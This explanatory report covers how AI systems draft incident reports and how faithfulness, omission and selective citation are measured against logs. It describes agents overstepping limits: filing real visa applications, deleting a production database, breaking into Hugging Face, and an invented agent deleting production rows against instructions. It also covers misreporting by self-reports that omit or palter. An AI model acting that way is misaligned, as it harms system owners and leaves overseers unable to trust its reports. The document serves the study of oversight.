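# AI-written incident reports: faithfulness, framing and checking against the logs

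## Why AI systems write incident reports, and an example log

An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong, for people who must judge it. Police officers write them after an arrest, hospitals after a wrong dose, and software companies after an outage. In software, the common form is the postmortem, which engineers write after the event. According to *Incident Postmortems*, documentation from Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, a postmortem explains what happened, why it happened and what would keep it from happening again. A reviewer is anyone who reads the report and bases a decision on it, such as a manager who has to approve a fix, a regulator or a judge. Most reviewers know the incident only from what they read.

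Large language models now draft many incident reports. The incident is often an ordinary one, such as a failed database, but sometimes an AI system is what went wrong. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website, where it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Demand for written accounts of such incidents is growing. In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish accounts of misbehaviour by its own models under a voluntary framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six. In October three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent oversteps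 its operator's controls. The agencies want developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and prepare after-action reports.

### Records and reports

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write, because software around it carries out its requests. Each action, such as reading a file or running a command, is a tool call. The reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers is its chain of thought. Anthropic studied four incidents in which its Claude models had got into other people's systems. In those runs, reasoning alternated with tool calls, with no human turn in between. Anthropic numbered each stretch of reasoning by the action that followed it, so the chain of thought for action 100 is whatever the model wrote between actions 99 and 100.

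A transcript is the full record of the messages, reasoning, actions and their results in one such run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, also calls it a "trace" or "trajectory". A log is a narrower record, in which the surrounding software, not the AI system, writes down events as they happen. For example, a database server adds a line to its log each time somebody connects.

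The distinction matters because the model wrote much of any transcript. If an agent's chain of thought contains the sentence "the tests now pass", the transcript proves only that the model wrote that sentence. Checking whether the tests pass requires the recorded result of the test run. Similarly, in an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent may end its run with "Your flight has been booked", but the guide uses "outcome" to mean whether a reservation exists in the database.

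An incident report is one step further from the events than the log or transcript, because its writer selects from that record and puts the selection into prose. How much can go wrong depends partly on who writes it. An agent may report on its own work, one model may report on another's behaviour, or a model may draft a text that an institution then signs. All three are in daily use, and they can overlap. For example, a company may well sign a report in which an agent describes its own work.

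### Agents that report on their own work

The self-report is the most common of these and the least noticeable, because agents produce it in the course of ordinary work. GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, offers an agent called Copilot that does programming tasks in the background. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025), when the agent finishes, it writes a summary of its changes into the pull request, the page where a colleague decides whether to accept the new code. If a team supplies a template, the agent fills in the team's own headings.

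GitHub keeps the record of the work separate from this summary. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that since March 2026, every commit (a saved set of changes) by the agent has included a permanent link to the full session logs, so that a reviewer can find out why the agent made a change. What GitHub calls "session logs" are closer to what this report calls transcripts. The link is useful because it puts the record one click away from the summary, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers read the record.

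A self-report can also be a confession. According to Jer Crane, the founder of the small software company PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups on April 24, 2026, with a single call to its cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent then wrote an account of what it had done, and Live Science took the headline of its article, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from that account. A confession needs to be checked against the log as much as a boast does, even if readers may be more inclined to trust it, because both are text that a model wrote about itself.

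### Drafts that an institution signs

Datadog's drafting tool produces reports of the institutional kind. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes how the company built the first version. The tool combined structured data from Datadog's incident-management product with the responders' conversation on Slack, a workplace chat service. The structured data included alerts, shared graphs, and fields such as "Customer Impact" that responders fill in by hand. A filter replaced suspected passwords and other secrets with placeholders before any of this reached a language model. The software then requested each section of the postmortem in a separate query and ran these queries in parallel, which cut the time for a full draft from more than 12 minutes to less than one. Further queries removed repetitions and checked facts.

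Le and colleagues compared the drafts with postmortems that engineers had written about the same incidents. The drafts did well at recalling exact events, while the engineers did better at explaining the wider technical setting and the next steps, as expected given that the models had received no data about the infrastructure. A more instructive weakness was that the drafts sometimes kept early statements that were later corrected. For example, a draft might repeat a Slack message saying that an incident had affected all regions, even though it later emerged that only customers connected to US West had lost data. The first version ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so these results are poor evidence about the quality of drafts today. But a chat channel during an outage is still full of guesses that were reasonable at the time, and whoever writes the postmortem,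 whether a person or a model, has to work out which of them turned out to be correct.

The current version of the tool returns its text in six fields, which Datadog's *Get an AI-generated incident postmortem* lists for programmers calling it from their own software.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | The incident in brief |
| System overview | The affected systems |
| Key timeline | The main events, in order |
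| Customer impact | What the incident did to customers |
| Lessons learned | What the organisation should take from it |
| Action items | Steps to prevent a recurrence |

Datadog's sample text lists an alert at 10:00, an engineer paged at 10:05 and a resolution at 10:30, and its conclusion is that the team needs to test under realistic load. A reader could look up the three times in a log but not the conclusion, which is advice. The finished document presents both in the same style.

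The draft's source material is also mixed. Datadog bases its postmortems on an incident timeline that holds relevant chat messages and automatic entries, such as the first page to the engineer on call and every change of severity. The timeline can also hold AI-written text. *Accelerate investigations with AI in Datadog Incident Response* (Maher, Rodman and Sandu) describes a feature that listens to the video calls in which engineers discuss an incident and posts an AI-generated summary to the timeline about every ten minutes. Only the automatic entries are strictly a log. A postmortem that draws on the rest may be an AI summary of an earlier AI summary of what people said on a call. PagerDuty (2026), which sells a competing product, announced AI-drafted reviews that similarly combine Slack, its own Scribe Agent and incident log entries, and promised to turn "hours of manual work into minutes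 of refinement".

A person is supposed to be the safeguard. Each Datadog postmortem has a named owner, by default the user who generated it, and a status that moves from Draft through In Review to Completed. Le and colleagues insisted that the author stays accountable. They labelled the machine's text and attached citations to important statements so that an engineer could go back to the original Slack message. They also worried that engineers, who learn from an incident by writing about it, would lose that benefit if somebody mistook a draft for the finished text. The safeguard still depends on the owner's diligence, because an owner can mark a postmortem "Completed", which Datadog defines as finished, without opening a single source.

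Police forces have adopted the same arrangement, with higher stakes for the people in the report. KVPR (2025), a public radio station in California, reported that the Fresno Police Department uses a tool called Draft One, which transcribes and summarises the audio from an officer's body camera and drafts a report that the officer can revise. A California law in force since January 1, 2026 requires such reports to disclose the use of AI and include the officer's verification, according to *SB 524* by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder. Departments must also keep the AI's first draft. The digital-rights group EFF says this is so that a judge, defence lawyer or auditor can see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. Utah requires officers to certify that they have checked the text for accuracy.

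The engineer who signs an outage report worked on the outage, and the officer who signs a police report was at the scene, so each can notice a false sentence from memory.

### One model reports on another

Nobody at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had such a memory to draw on in July 2026. An autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that worked through many short-lived computing environments and left an action log of more than 17,000 events. The security team gave the log to language models to find out what had happened.

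The team first submitted the material to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests. The analysis involved sending in large quantities of real attack commands and working exploit code, and the guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's learned parameters and run it on their own machines. Running GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own systems avoided the providers' guardrails and kept the attacker's data, along with the credentials it referred to, inside those systems.

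Analysis agents running on GLM-5.2 rebuilt the timeline, extracted the technical traces that defenders use to recognise an intruder, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Separating damage from decoys requires judgement, and anyone who later reads the timeline relies on that judgement. The team chose GLM-5.2 because it was available and private. Those reasons have no bearing on how accurately it reports, and the disclosure gives no error rate for the reconstruction.

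*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that five days after the disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model of its own. The company had been testing them on hacking problems. GLM-5.2 had therefore been reporting on another company's models, and Hugging Face did not yet know whose they were.

### Why people cannot simply read everything

When an outage has only a few dozen timeline entries, people can read the log themselves, and a tool like Datadog's saves them the labour. The Hugging Face log is much longer. Fortune (2026) puts the total at 17,600 actions, most of which failed and led nowhere, while the rest gradually opened a path into the company's systems. At thirty seconds an entry, one analyst would need about 147 hours, or eighteen working days, to read it, and the stolen credentials might still be in use during that time.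 Thirty seconds is also optimistic, because the importance of a command is often clear only after reading another one several thousand entries later. Hugging Face itself listed "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the things that AI attackers have increased.

A large team could still have read that log, though late. Other collections are too large for any team to read. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after its own incidents, and at one minute each they would take one person about four thousand working years to read. A single run in those incidents could represent 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered about 1,300 very long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Its outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and they also gave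 most of the reading to AI agents.

At this scale, a person can read the report and look at a few points in the record, but cannot read the whole record and form an independent view. They usually rely on the report to choose those points.

### An invented log of ten events

The invented log below is short, so readers can check any report on it against the whole log. In this example, a company has asked a coding agent to repair a migration script, a small program that changes the structure or contents of a database. The company has a production database, which holds live customer data, and a staging database, a copy that engineers use for testing.

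1. The operator instructs the agent to work in the staging database only.
2. The agent runs the tests; 2 of 12 fail.
3. The agent edits the migration script.
4. The agent runs the tests again; 11 pass and 1 is skipped.
5. The agent opens a file that holds a production password.
6. The agent connects to the production database.
7. The agent deletes 340 rows there.
8. An alert fires.
9. The agent restores 338 rows from backup.
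10. The agent commits the change with the message "remove stale rows".

A skipped test, as in event 4, is one that the testing software did not run, so the log records neither a pass nor a failure for it. The alert in event 8 is an automatic message from monitoring software to the engineers on duty. In event 10, the surrounding software recorded the commit and its message, but the agent wrote the message's three words, which are the only place in the log where the agent describes its own work.

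The log contains no chain of thought, so it shows that the agent opened the file in event 5 but not why. The transcript of the same run would also include anything the agent wrote between actions, the contents of the file, and the exact command that deleted the rows.

A reviewer could learn about these events through any of the three arrangements. The agent might summarise them in its pull request, or the company might give the log to a second model and ask what happened. A drafting tool might combine the alert with the chat among the engineers woken by it, and produce a postmortem for the head of engineering to sign. The reviewer here is the head of engineering, who was asleep at the time and has to decide by the afternoon whether the agent keeps its access.

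## Faithfulness: whether the log supports each statement

Suppose the head of engineering receives a report of four sentences about the ten events. According to the report, the agent edited the migration script, all 12 tests pass, the alert was a false alarm, and the agent restored 338 rows from backup. Each sentence makes one claim, meaning one statement that somebody can check. The faithfulness of the report is the share of its claims that the log supports:

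faithfulness = (claims the log supports) ÷ (all claims in the report)

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the migration script | Event 3 records the edit | Supported |
| All 12 tests pass | Event 4 records 11 passes and 1 skipped test | Contradicted |
| The alert was a false alarm | Event 8 records the alert but no cause | Unsupported |
| The agent restored 338 rows from backup | Event 9 records the restoration | Supported |

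The log supports two claims out of four, so the report scores 0.5.

That score depends on how the checker divides the report into claims. The last sentence could just as well be counted as three claims (the agent restored rows, there were 338 of them, and they came from a backup), which would raise the score to 4 out of 6, or 0.67, without any change to the report. The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so the harmless remark about editing the script offsets the false one about the tests, which matters far more to somebody deciding whether the agent keeps its access. A faithfulness score is therefore most useful with a list of the failed claims.

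### Truth, honesty and success

A claim can be true without being supported by the log. An engineer on duty might know that this alert misfires every night. The report would then be right about the false alarm, even though the log doesn't show this. A claim can also be faithful to the log but false, as "338 rows" would be if the backup software miscounted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between factuality with respect to a given document and factuality with respect to the world.

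Faithfulness is hardest to reconcile with factual accuracy when a model's own knowledge disagrees with its source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that silently override the document they are summarising, and attributes this to alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers want. One of its prompts tells the model to report only what the document states and not to judge whether it is true. A silent correction might help the reader of a news digest, but in an incident report it removes evidence, because the wrong entry may be what an investigator needs to find. The commit message in event 10, "remove stale rows", is a small example. A faithful report can state that the agent described the rows as stale in its commit message, but not that they were stale, because the log doesn't show that.

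An unfaithful claim can be a mistake or a lie. If the log says "11 pass and 1 is skipped", a model might write "all 12 tests pass" because it misread the line, or it might have read the line correctly and deceived its reader. The claim gets the same score either way, and telling the two cases apart takes evidence about what the model believed.

Faithfulness is also separate from success at the task. "The agent deleted 340 production rows after an instruction to stay in staging" is a faithful account of a failure. An agent that repaired the script flawlessly could still describe its work wrongly, so a high score on a programming test doesn't guarantee faithful reports.

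### Distorting the source and adding to it

Researchers studied this problem in automatic summaries well before models wrote postmortems. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had four systems summarise each of 500 BBC articles in one sentence. Three trained annotators marked every part of each summary that the article did not support. Maynez and colleagues distinguished two kinds of this unsupported text, which the field calls hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article named him as a likely candidate for the job. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks, as when another system gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

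In the report to the head of engineering, "all 12 tests pass" is intrinsic because it misstates a result in the log, and "false alarm" is extrinsic because nothing in the log supports it. The checker can refute the claim about the tests with a single log line, but has to search the entire log to show that nothing supports "false alarm". That search is quick with ten events and slow with the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face case.

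Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, usually an extrinsic one, meaning an addition the article didn't support. Those systems and rates are long obsolete, but the finding that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong as well as unsupported has aged better. By the same standard, 77% of the journalists' own summaries contained hallucinations. BBC writers often put facts in an opening sentence that the rest of the article never repeats, and Maynez and colleagues presumed that these facts were true, so a well-informed writer can also get a low score.

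Maynez and colleagues concluded that a summary may include information that isn't in the source if it is true and improves the summary. That seems right for news but not for incident reports. General knowledge about what usually sets off a database alert is only weak evidence about what set off a particular one. Reviewers at least need to see which sentences come from general knowledge.

### How the scoring became automatic

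Human annotation is slow, so models now do most of the scoring. Older automatic scores counted the words a summary shared with a reference summary written by a person. Maynez and colleagues found that these scores correlated only weakly with annotators' judgements of faithfulness, at 0.16 to 0.20. A classifier trained to recognise entailment did better, at 0.43. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second.

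FactCC, a method from 2019, uses a model to compare each sentence of a summary with the source and label it as entailed or not. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) objects that this yes-or-no label cannot distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. FactCC also has no label for a sentence that is only partly supported, such as "The agent edited the script and all 12 tests pass" if the log shows the edit but not the passing tests.

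FActScore (2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, each too small to be partly right, and checks them one at a time. It was first tested on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. Replacing Wikipedia with the log gives the formula above. *CHI* (2026) describes a successor called SAFE that looks facts up on the web, which is little help with a database failure that nobody outside the company knows about. It also criticises this type of method for reducing all errors to a single score. A summary with three wrong names scores the same as one with three wrong quantities, although the errors need different remedies. Sentence-level scoring is still used despite this criticism. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials by the share of sentences to which a classifier gave more than a 50% probability of entailment.

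None of these methods penalize a report for what it omits. Maynez and colleagues noticed the problem early, pointing out that any document entails its own first sentence. Similarly, a report that consists only of "The agent edited the migration script" has a faithfulness of 1.0 if the log shows that edit.

### Recent scores on documents

The best-known current tests ask models to work from ordinary documents. FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and a request, and automated judges decide whether its long answer stays within the document. In the results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro came first in the wider suite, which also covers general knowledge, web search and images,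 and Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports large gains over Gemini 2.5 Pro in knowledge and search. It still scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding, so knowing more evidently does not make a model stick to its source. The best score on the first version of the test (Google DeepMind, 2024) was 83.6%, but the 2025 results come from a second version with different judges, so the lower scores do not show that models got worse.

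Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard based on summaries of more than 7,700 articles. Vectara instructs each model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and its detector then flags summaries that seem to depart from the article. When Gemini 3 Pro was new, the detector flagged 13.6% of its summaries. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%, while the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Rates rose with the length and complexity of the article, so long technical logs may also be harder to summarize faithfully.

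All of these models have successors, so the figures are weak evidence of today's failure rates. The judges' errors are a more lasting concern. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from the same company, reports that both purpose-built detectors and general models used as judges struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), checkers catch swapped names and flipped negations fairly well but still struggle to detect changed quantities, reversed causes and reordered events reliably. An incident report consists largely of quantities, causes and the order of events, so an automatic score is likely to be least reliable on the statements a reviewer most needs to check.

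### A test on incident logs

*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tests faithfulness directly on logs. The three researchers work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. They built synthetic logs from 90 public incident reports because collecting real logs from many companies and paying experts to write a model answer for each would have cost too much. A language model turned each report into a structured description of the system, covering its components, the kinds of log line each one writes, and how the mix of lines changes as the failure develops. The model then wrote a program that simulates the system and prints a log, 56,000 lines long on average. It also wrote a reference summary from the same description, and was instructed to include only what is observable in the log.

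The agent under test receives the log, a Python interpreter for searching it, and a fixed question that asks for a phase-by-phase account and a diagnosis, with evidence and a stated level of certainty. Two judge models compare the answer with the reference and score it from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.73, just under the 0.75 that Iakovlev and colleagues treat as the threshold for a reliable reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 0.49. Hugging Face used a later version, GLM-5.2, to reconstruct its break-in.

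The overall scores hide uneven results. The top models scored close to the maximum on diagnosis, but typically levelled off between 0.7 and 0.8 on the progression of events and on whether the cited evidence supported the conclusions. Where GPT-5.4 scored worst on evidence, it had mostly left out or misread the critical log entries. A report can therefore identify the right cause but give the wrong reasons for it, and a reviewer who only checks whether the diagnosis sounds plausible will not notice the error.

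The judges never see the log, a limitation Iakovlev and colleagues acknowledge. They measure resemblance to a reference summary, which is only a proxy for faithfulness. One judge sometimes took marks off for harmless extra details. As a check, a human evaluator graded 25 of the summaries against the logs and ranked the five models in the same order as the judges had. But the evaluator gave GPT-5.4 an average of 0.95, while the judges gave it 0.63 on the same problems. The evaluator used a shorter and more lenient set of rules, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the ranking deserves more confidence than the absolute scores. The synthetic logs also contain less unrelated noise than real production logs, which probably makes the task easier.

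### Why a log is harder than an article

A journalist has already put the events of a news article in order, explained them and left out most of what is irrelevant. Nobody has done this for a log, which records many things happening at once, and neighbouring lines may be related only by when they were written. One of the benchmark's incidents comes from a 2016 outage at Buildkite, whose service builds and tests other companies' software. Its web dashboard failed while another part of the system, which used the same database, kept running. During the partial recovery, some of the dashboard's health checks succeeded while others failed. Some log lines therefore support the claim "the service was down" and others contradict it. The claim can be checked only if it specifies which part of the service was down, and when.

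A check also applies only to the version and state that were tested. Event 4 in the invented log is evidence about the script as it stood after event 3. If the agent had edited the script again before committing it, the log line would be the same, but it would no longer support a present-tense claim about the tests. Similarly, a successful test in staging doesn't establish that the production database is sound. Later events in a log often make earlier entries out of date, which rarely happens within a news article.

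Logs can also be too long for a model to read in full. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at the Chinese technology company Huawei. Half an hour of an incident there can generate over two million log lines, about 26,000 times as much text as the tool's language model accepts in one request. The tool samples the lines, groups similar ones, and identifies values that appear far more often in errors than in successes. The model receives only this digest. This makes the job feasible, but the model cannot report an event that the sampling missed.

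### Writing from prepared evidence

*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) also puts other software between the log and the model that writes the report, in this case a report on a cyberattack. The work was motivated partly by a study of Google security analysts, which the paper cites for the finding that fully automatic summaries often omit details and introduce errors. Its detector reads records from computers and the network, estimates what stage an attack has reached, picks out the key events and times, and chooses a countermeasure. The reporting model receives these results as labelled fields, with an instruction to add nothing. The system then splits the finished report into claims, checks each against the evidence, and generates a new report if fewer than 80% of the claims are supported.

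Faithfulness, the share of claims that the evidence supports, was 0.92 with this procedure and 0.68 when the same language model was given lightly processed evidence. Part of the gain is built in, because the system's final check filters reports by the same measure used to grade them. But the system still scored 0.86 without that check, so most of the improvement must come from the earlier steps.

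The gains were measured on LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, and a current model would probably start from a higher baseline and improve less. A fixed template that copies the evidence into set phrases should be almost perfectly faithful, yet it scored only 0.72, which raises doubts about how claims were matched to evidence. A more fundamental problem is that Phan and colleagues measured support against the detector's output, not the raw log. If the detector mistakes a routine backup for data theft, a report that repeats the mistake is scored as fully supported.

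Even when 92% of claims are supported, most reports may contain at least one unsupported claim. If each claim in a 20-claim report had an independent 92% chance of being supported, the whole report would be supported only about 19% of the time (0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19). Errors in real reports probably cluster, which would make fully supported reports more common than that. Phan and colleagues measure the share of claims that are supported, while Vectara counts whole summaries and studies of coding agents count reports with an unfaithful claim, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

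### Claims about causes

The first four sentences of the invented report were easy to check, but a causal claim would be harder. Suppose the report had a fifth sentence, "The deletion set off the alert." This means, roughly, that the alert would not have fired without the deletion. The log can't establish that, because it records only what happened. Most engineers would believe the claim, and the log is consistent with it, since the deletion is event 7 and the alert is event 8. But the alert might have been a response to the unfamiliar connection in event 6, or to a full disk on another machine.

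Maynez and colleagues did not count anything that a reader can infer from the document as a hallucination, so whether the claim is supported depends on how strong the inference has to be. A strict checker requires the log to establish the cause and gives the five-sentence report 2 out of 5, or 0.4. A lenient checker accepts the natural reading and gives it 3 out of 5, or 0.6, though neither has misread the log. This kind of disagreement may account for some of the gap when two studies report different rates of unfaithfulness.

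Some logs do record causes. In the Buildkite example, the dashboard's health check logged that it failed because of a database timeout, and the load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, logged that it had no healthy servers left. Those lines support a causal claim because programmers wrote the software to record the reason along with the failure. However, the log shows only that the database was overloaded, not why, and the reference summary leaves open whether the reason was a surge in traffic, a loss of capacity or a change in how connections were shared. In the invented log, the full text of the alert might satisfy even the strict checker, for example if it read "340 rows missing from the customer table".

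Models sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. In an example from Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues' tool, the statistical stage found that one version of the client software appeared in 26.5% of the error entries and in none of the successful ones. The model's report described that version as "responsible for 26.5% of errors". The evidence supports the percentage but doesn't establish that the version was responsible. The same digest also singled out a particular server, which might have been at fault if users of that version happened to connect through it.

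In tests on 11 past incidents, run ten times each, the tool included the true cause among its top three suggestions in over 90% of runs. But some of its errors are worrying. In several cases the earlier stages had found the true cause and passed it on, but the model ranked it below a more "interesting" explanation that fitted its general knowledge. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues' partial remedy is to reprint the statistics word for word beneath the model's account. An engineer can check them against the stored log in under thirty seconds and can see which parts are counts and which are the model's interpretation.

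A writer can make the same separation in a sentence: "The alert fired after the agent deleted 340 rows; the deletion probably caused it, but the log does not record the cause." Iakovlev and colleagues require something similar in their fixed question. They allow "highly likely" only for a conclusion that is directly visible in the log, and require "moderately supported" for one that needs a bridging inference and "speculative" for one where several explanations remain open. Their judges mark down answers that express more certainty than the evidence allows.

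A checker should require some evidence for hedged statements too, because hedging can be misused. "The alert may have been a false alarm" is almost impossible to refute, so a checker that accepts every "may" would pass it. But nothing in the log suggests a false alarm, and the deletion of 340 rows one event earlier is evidence against one. A busy head of engineering could easily take the sentence as a reason to stop worrying about the alert.

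## Omission and selective citation: true reports that leave out what matters

A report can contain only true, supported statements and still lead the head of engineering to the wrong decision. For example, it might read: "The agent edited the migration script. It ran the tests, with 11 passes and 1 skip. It restored 338 rows from backup." The log supports every claim, so the report's faithfulness is 1.0. But the report omits that the agent had deleted those rows itself, from a database other than the one its operator had told it to use. Without that fact, most readers would conclude that the agent had repaired a script and rescued some data.

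Faithfulness misses this because it counts only the claims that a report makes. Coverage starts from the log instead. It is the share of logged events that the report mentions, and omission is the remainder:

coverage = (logged events the report mentions) ÷ (all logged events)

omission = 1 − coverage

The report mentions events 3, 4 and 9, so its omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A report with an omission of 0.7 can still be useful. "The agent connected to the production database, deleted 340 rows there and restored 338 of them" also mentions three events, but it contains most of what the head of engineering needs.

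The second report is better because it covers more of the material events, meaning those that could change the reviewer's decision. For the decision about the agent's access, these are events 6 to 9: the connection to production, the deletion, the alert and the restoration. The second report mentions three of them, while the first mentions only the restoration, the one event of the four that reflects well on the agent. From the restoration alone, a reader can't tell that two rows are still missing.

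### True statements that mislead

Adding log references to the first report would make it look more trustworthy, but it would be just as misleading. A reviewer who looked up events 3, 4 and 9 would find all three as described. In selective citation, the writer cites real evidence for each claim and leaves out the evidence that points the other way. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, classifies the selective use of real sources as "pragmatic distortion", separate from inventing a source. Citations like the ones Datadog attaches to its drafts help an engineer check what a draft contains, but they don't show what it leaves out.

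Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, offer a formula for one-sided selection:

selection = (share of favourable facts included) − (share of adverse facts included)

If events 3, 4 and 9 count as favourable to the agent and events 6, 7 and 8 as adverse, the first report scores 3/3 − 0/3 = 1, the maximum.

Their results are more reassuring than this example. They gave 12 model configurations six short facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, in each of 160 invented situations. Each configuration wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. Adding the goal raised the selection score by at most 0.03, whereas dropping a single adverse fact would raise it by 0.33. The models changed the order and wording of the facts far more than the selection. However, six short facts fit easily into a summary, so the models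 had little reason to drop any, while someone summarising a log with thousands of entries has to choose which to include.

People also mislead with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. The paper distinguishes this from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which withholds information. In one experiment, 550 people imagined that a buyer asked whether the car they were selling had ever had problems, when it had twice failed to start. Of those choosing between the truth and a flat denial, 55% chose the denial. Of those choosing between the truth and a palter (the car drives smoothly, and it started last week in freezing weather), 71% chose the palter, even though it gave them a 60% chance of a bonus, compared with 80% for the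 denial.

Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, 52% of whom said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations. This survey deserves less weight than the experiment. Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, has faced questions about the data in other papers. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who handled the data for this paper, three co-authors state that Gino helped collect data for the survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth did not know.

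People who palter, or mislead with true statements, defend the tactic by pointing out that every statement was true, while their targets object to the false impression. Anyone who grades an incident report on faithfulness alone is applying the palterer's standard, because they check whether its statements are true but not whether together they mislead the reader.

Paltering implies an intention to mislead, though, and the text of a report can't show that a model had one. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured paltering by having another model judge whether an answer used partial truths to mislead. In a simulated shop, training on human feedback raised the rate of paltering by 57.8%, and the loss to buyers associated with paltering nearly doubled. The trained models were small Llama models, now several generations old, and human annotators often disagreed about which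 answers counted as paltering. The study is better evidence that such training can produce paltering than of how common it is today.

### How much of the log reaches a self-report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured omission in ordinary work. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers had coding agents work on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in all. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its self-report. A language model split the reports into claims, and a combination of fixed rules and a second model matched each claim to at most one action in the log. The formula is the one above, with actions as the events:

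omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim matches) ÷ (all actions in the log)

In the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, omission averaged 0.906, meaning the reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

This omission figure reflects the length of the reports more than their candour. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Because each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions has an omission rate of at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, however well the agent chooses them. "I read the configuration files" might truthfully describe twenty actions, but it counts as one. The measure also gives every action the same weight. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified 1,148 commands, 0.3% of the total, that looked irreversible, such as forced overwrites of shared code and deletions of whole folders. The share of those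 commands that agents mentioned would be far more useful to a reviewer than the overall average, but the paper doesn't give it.

A second measurement depends less on the number of claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and asked it to list which of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, the agent had taken. They compared each list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls for both missing and invented actions. The average was 0.20. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in reports on work where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Nearly all the reports are sparse, so a reviewer can't treat sparseness as a warning sign.

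The more worrying result concerns which actions the reports describe. Agents often write a plan before they act, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan, the log and the report into three sequences of action types. They compared these by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, even if other steps come in between:

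divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ (length of plan)

repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ (length of report) − LCS(report, log) ÷ (length of report)

Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but finds nothing to edit, so it reads the file and runs the tests twice. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. If the report still lists reading, editing and testing, repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3.

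In the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, the median repair was zero, so the reports were not generally skewed towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), and in the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, the report typically resembled the plan more than the log. Adjusting for sequence length made little difference.

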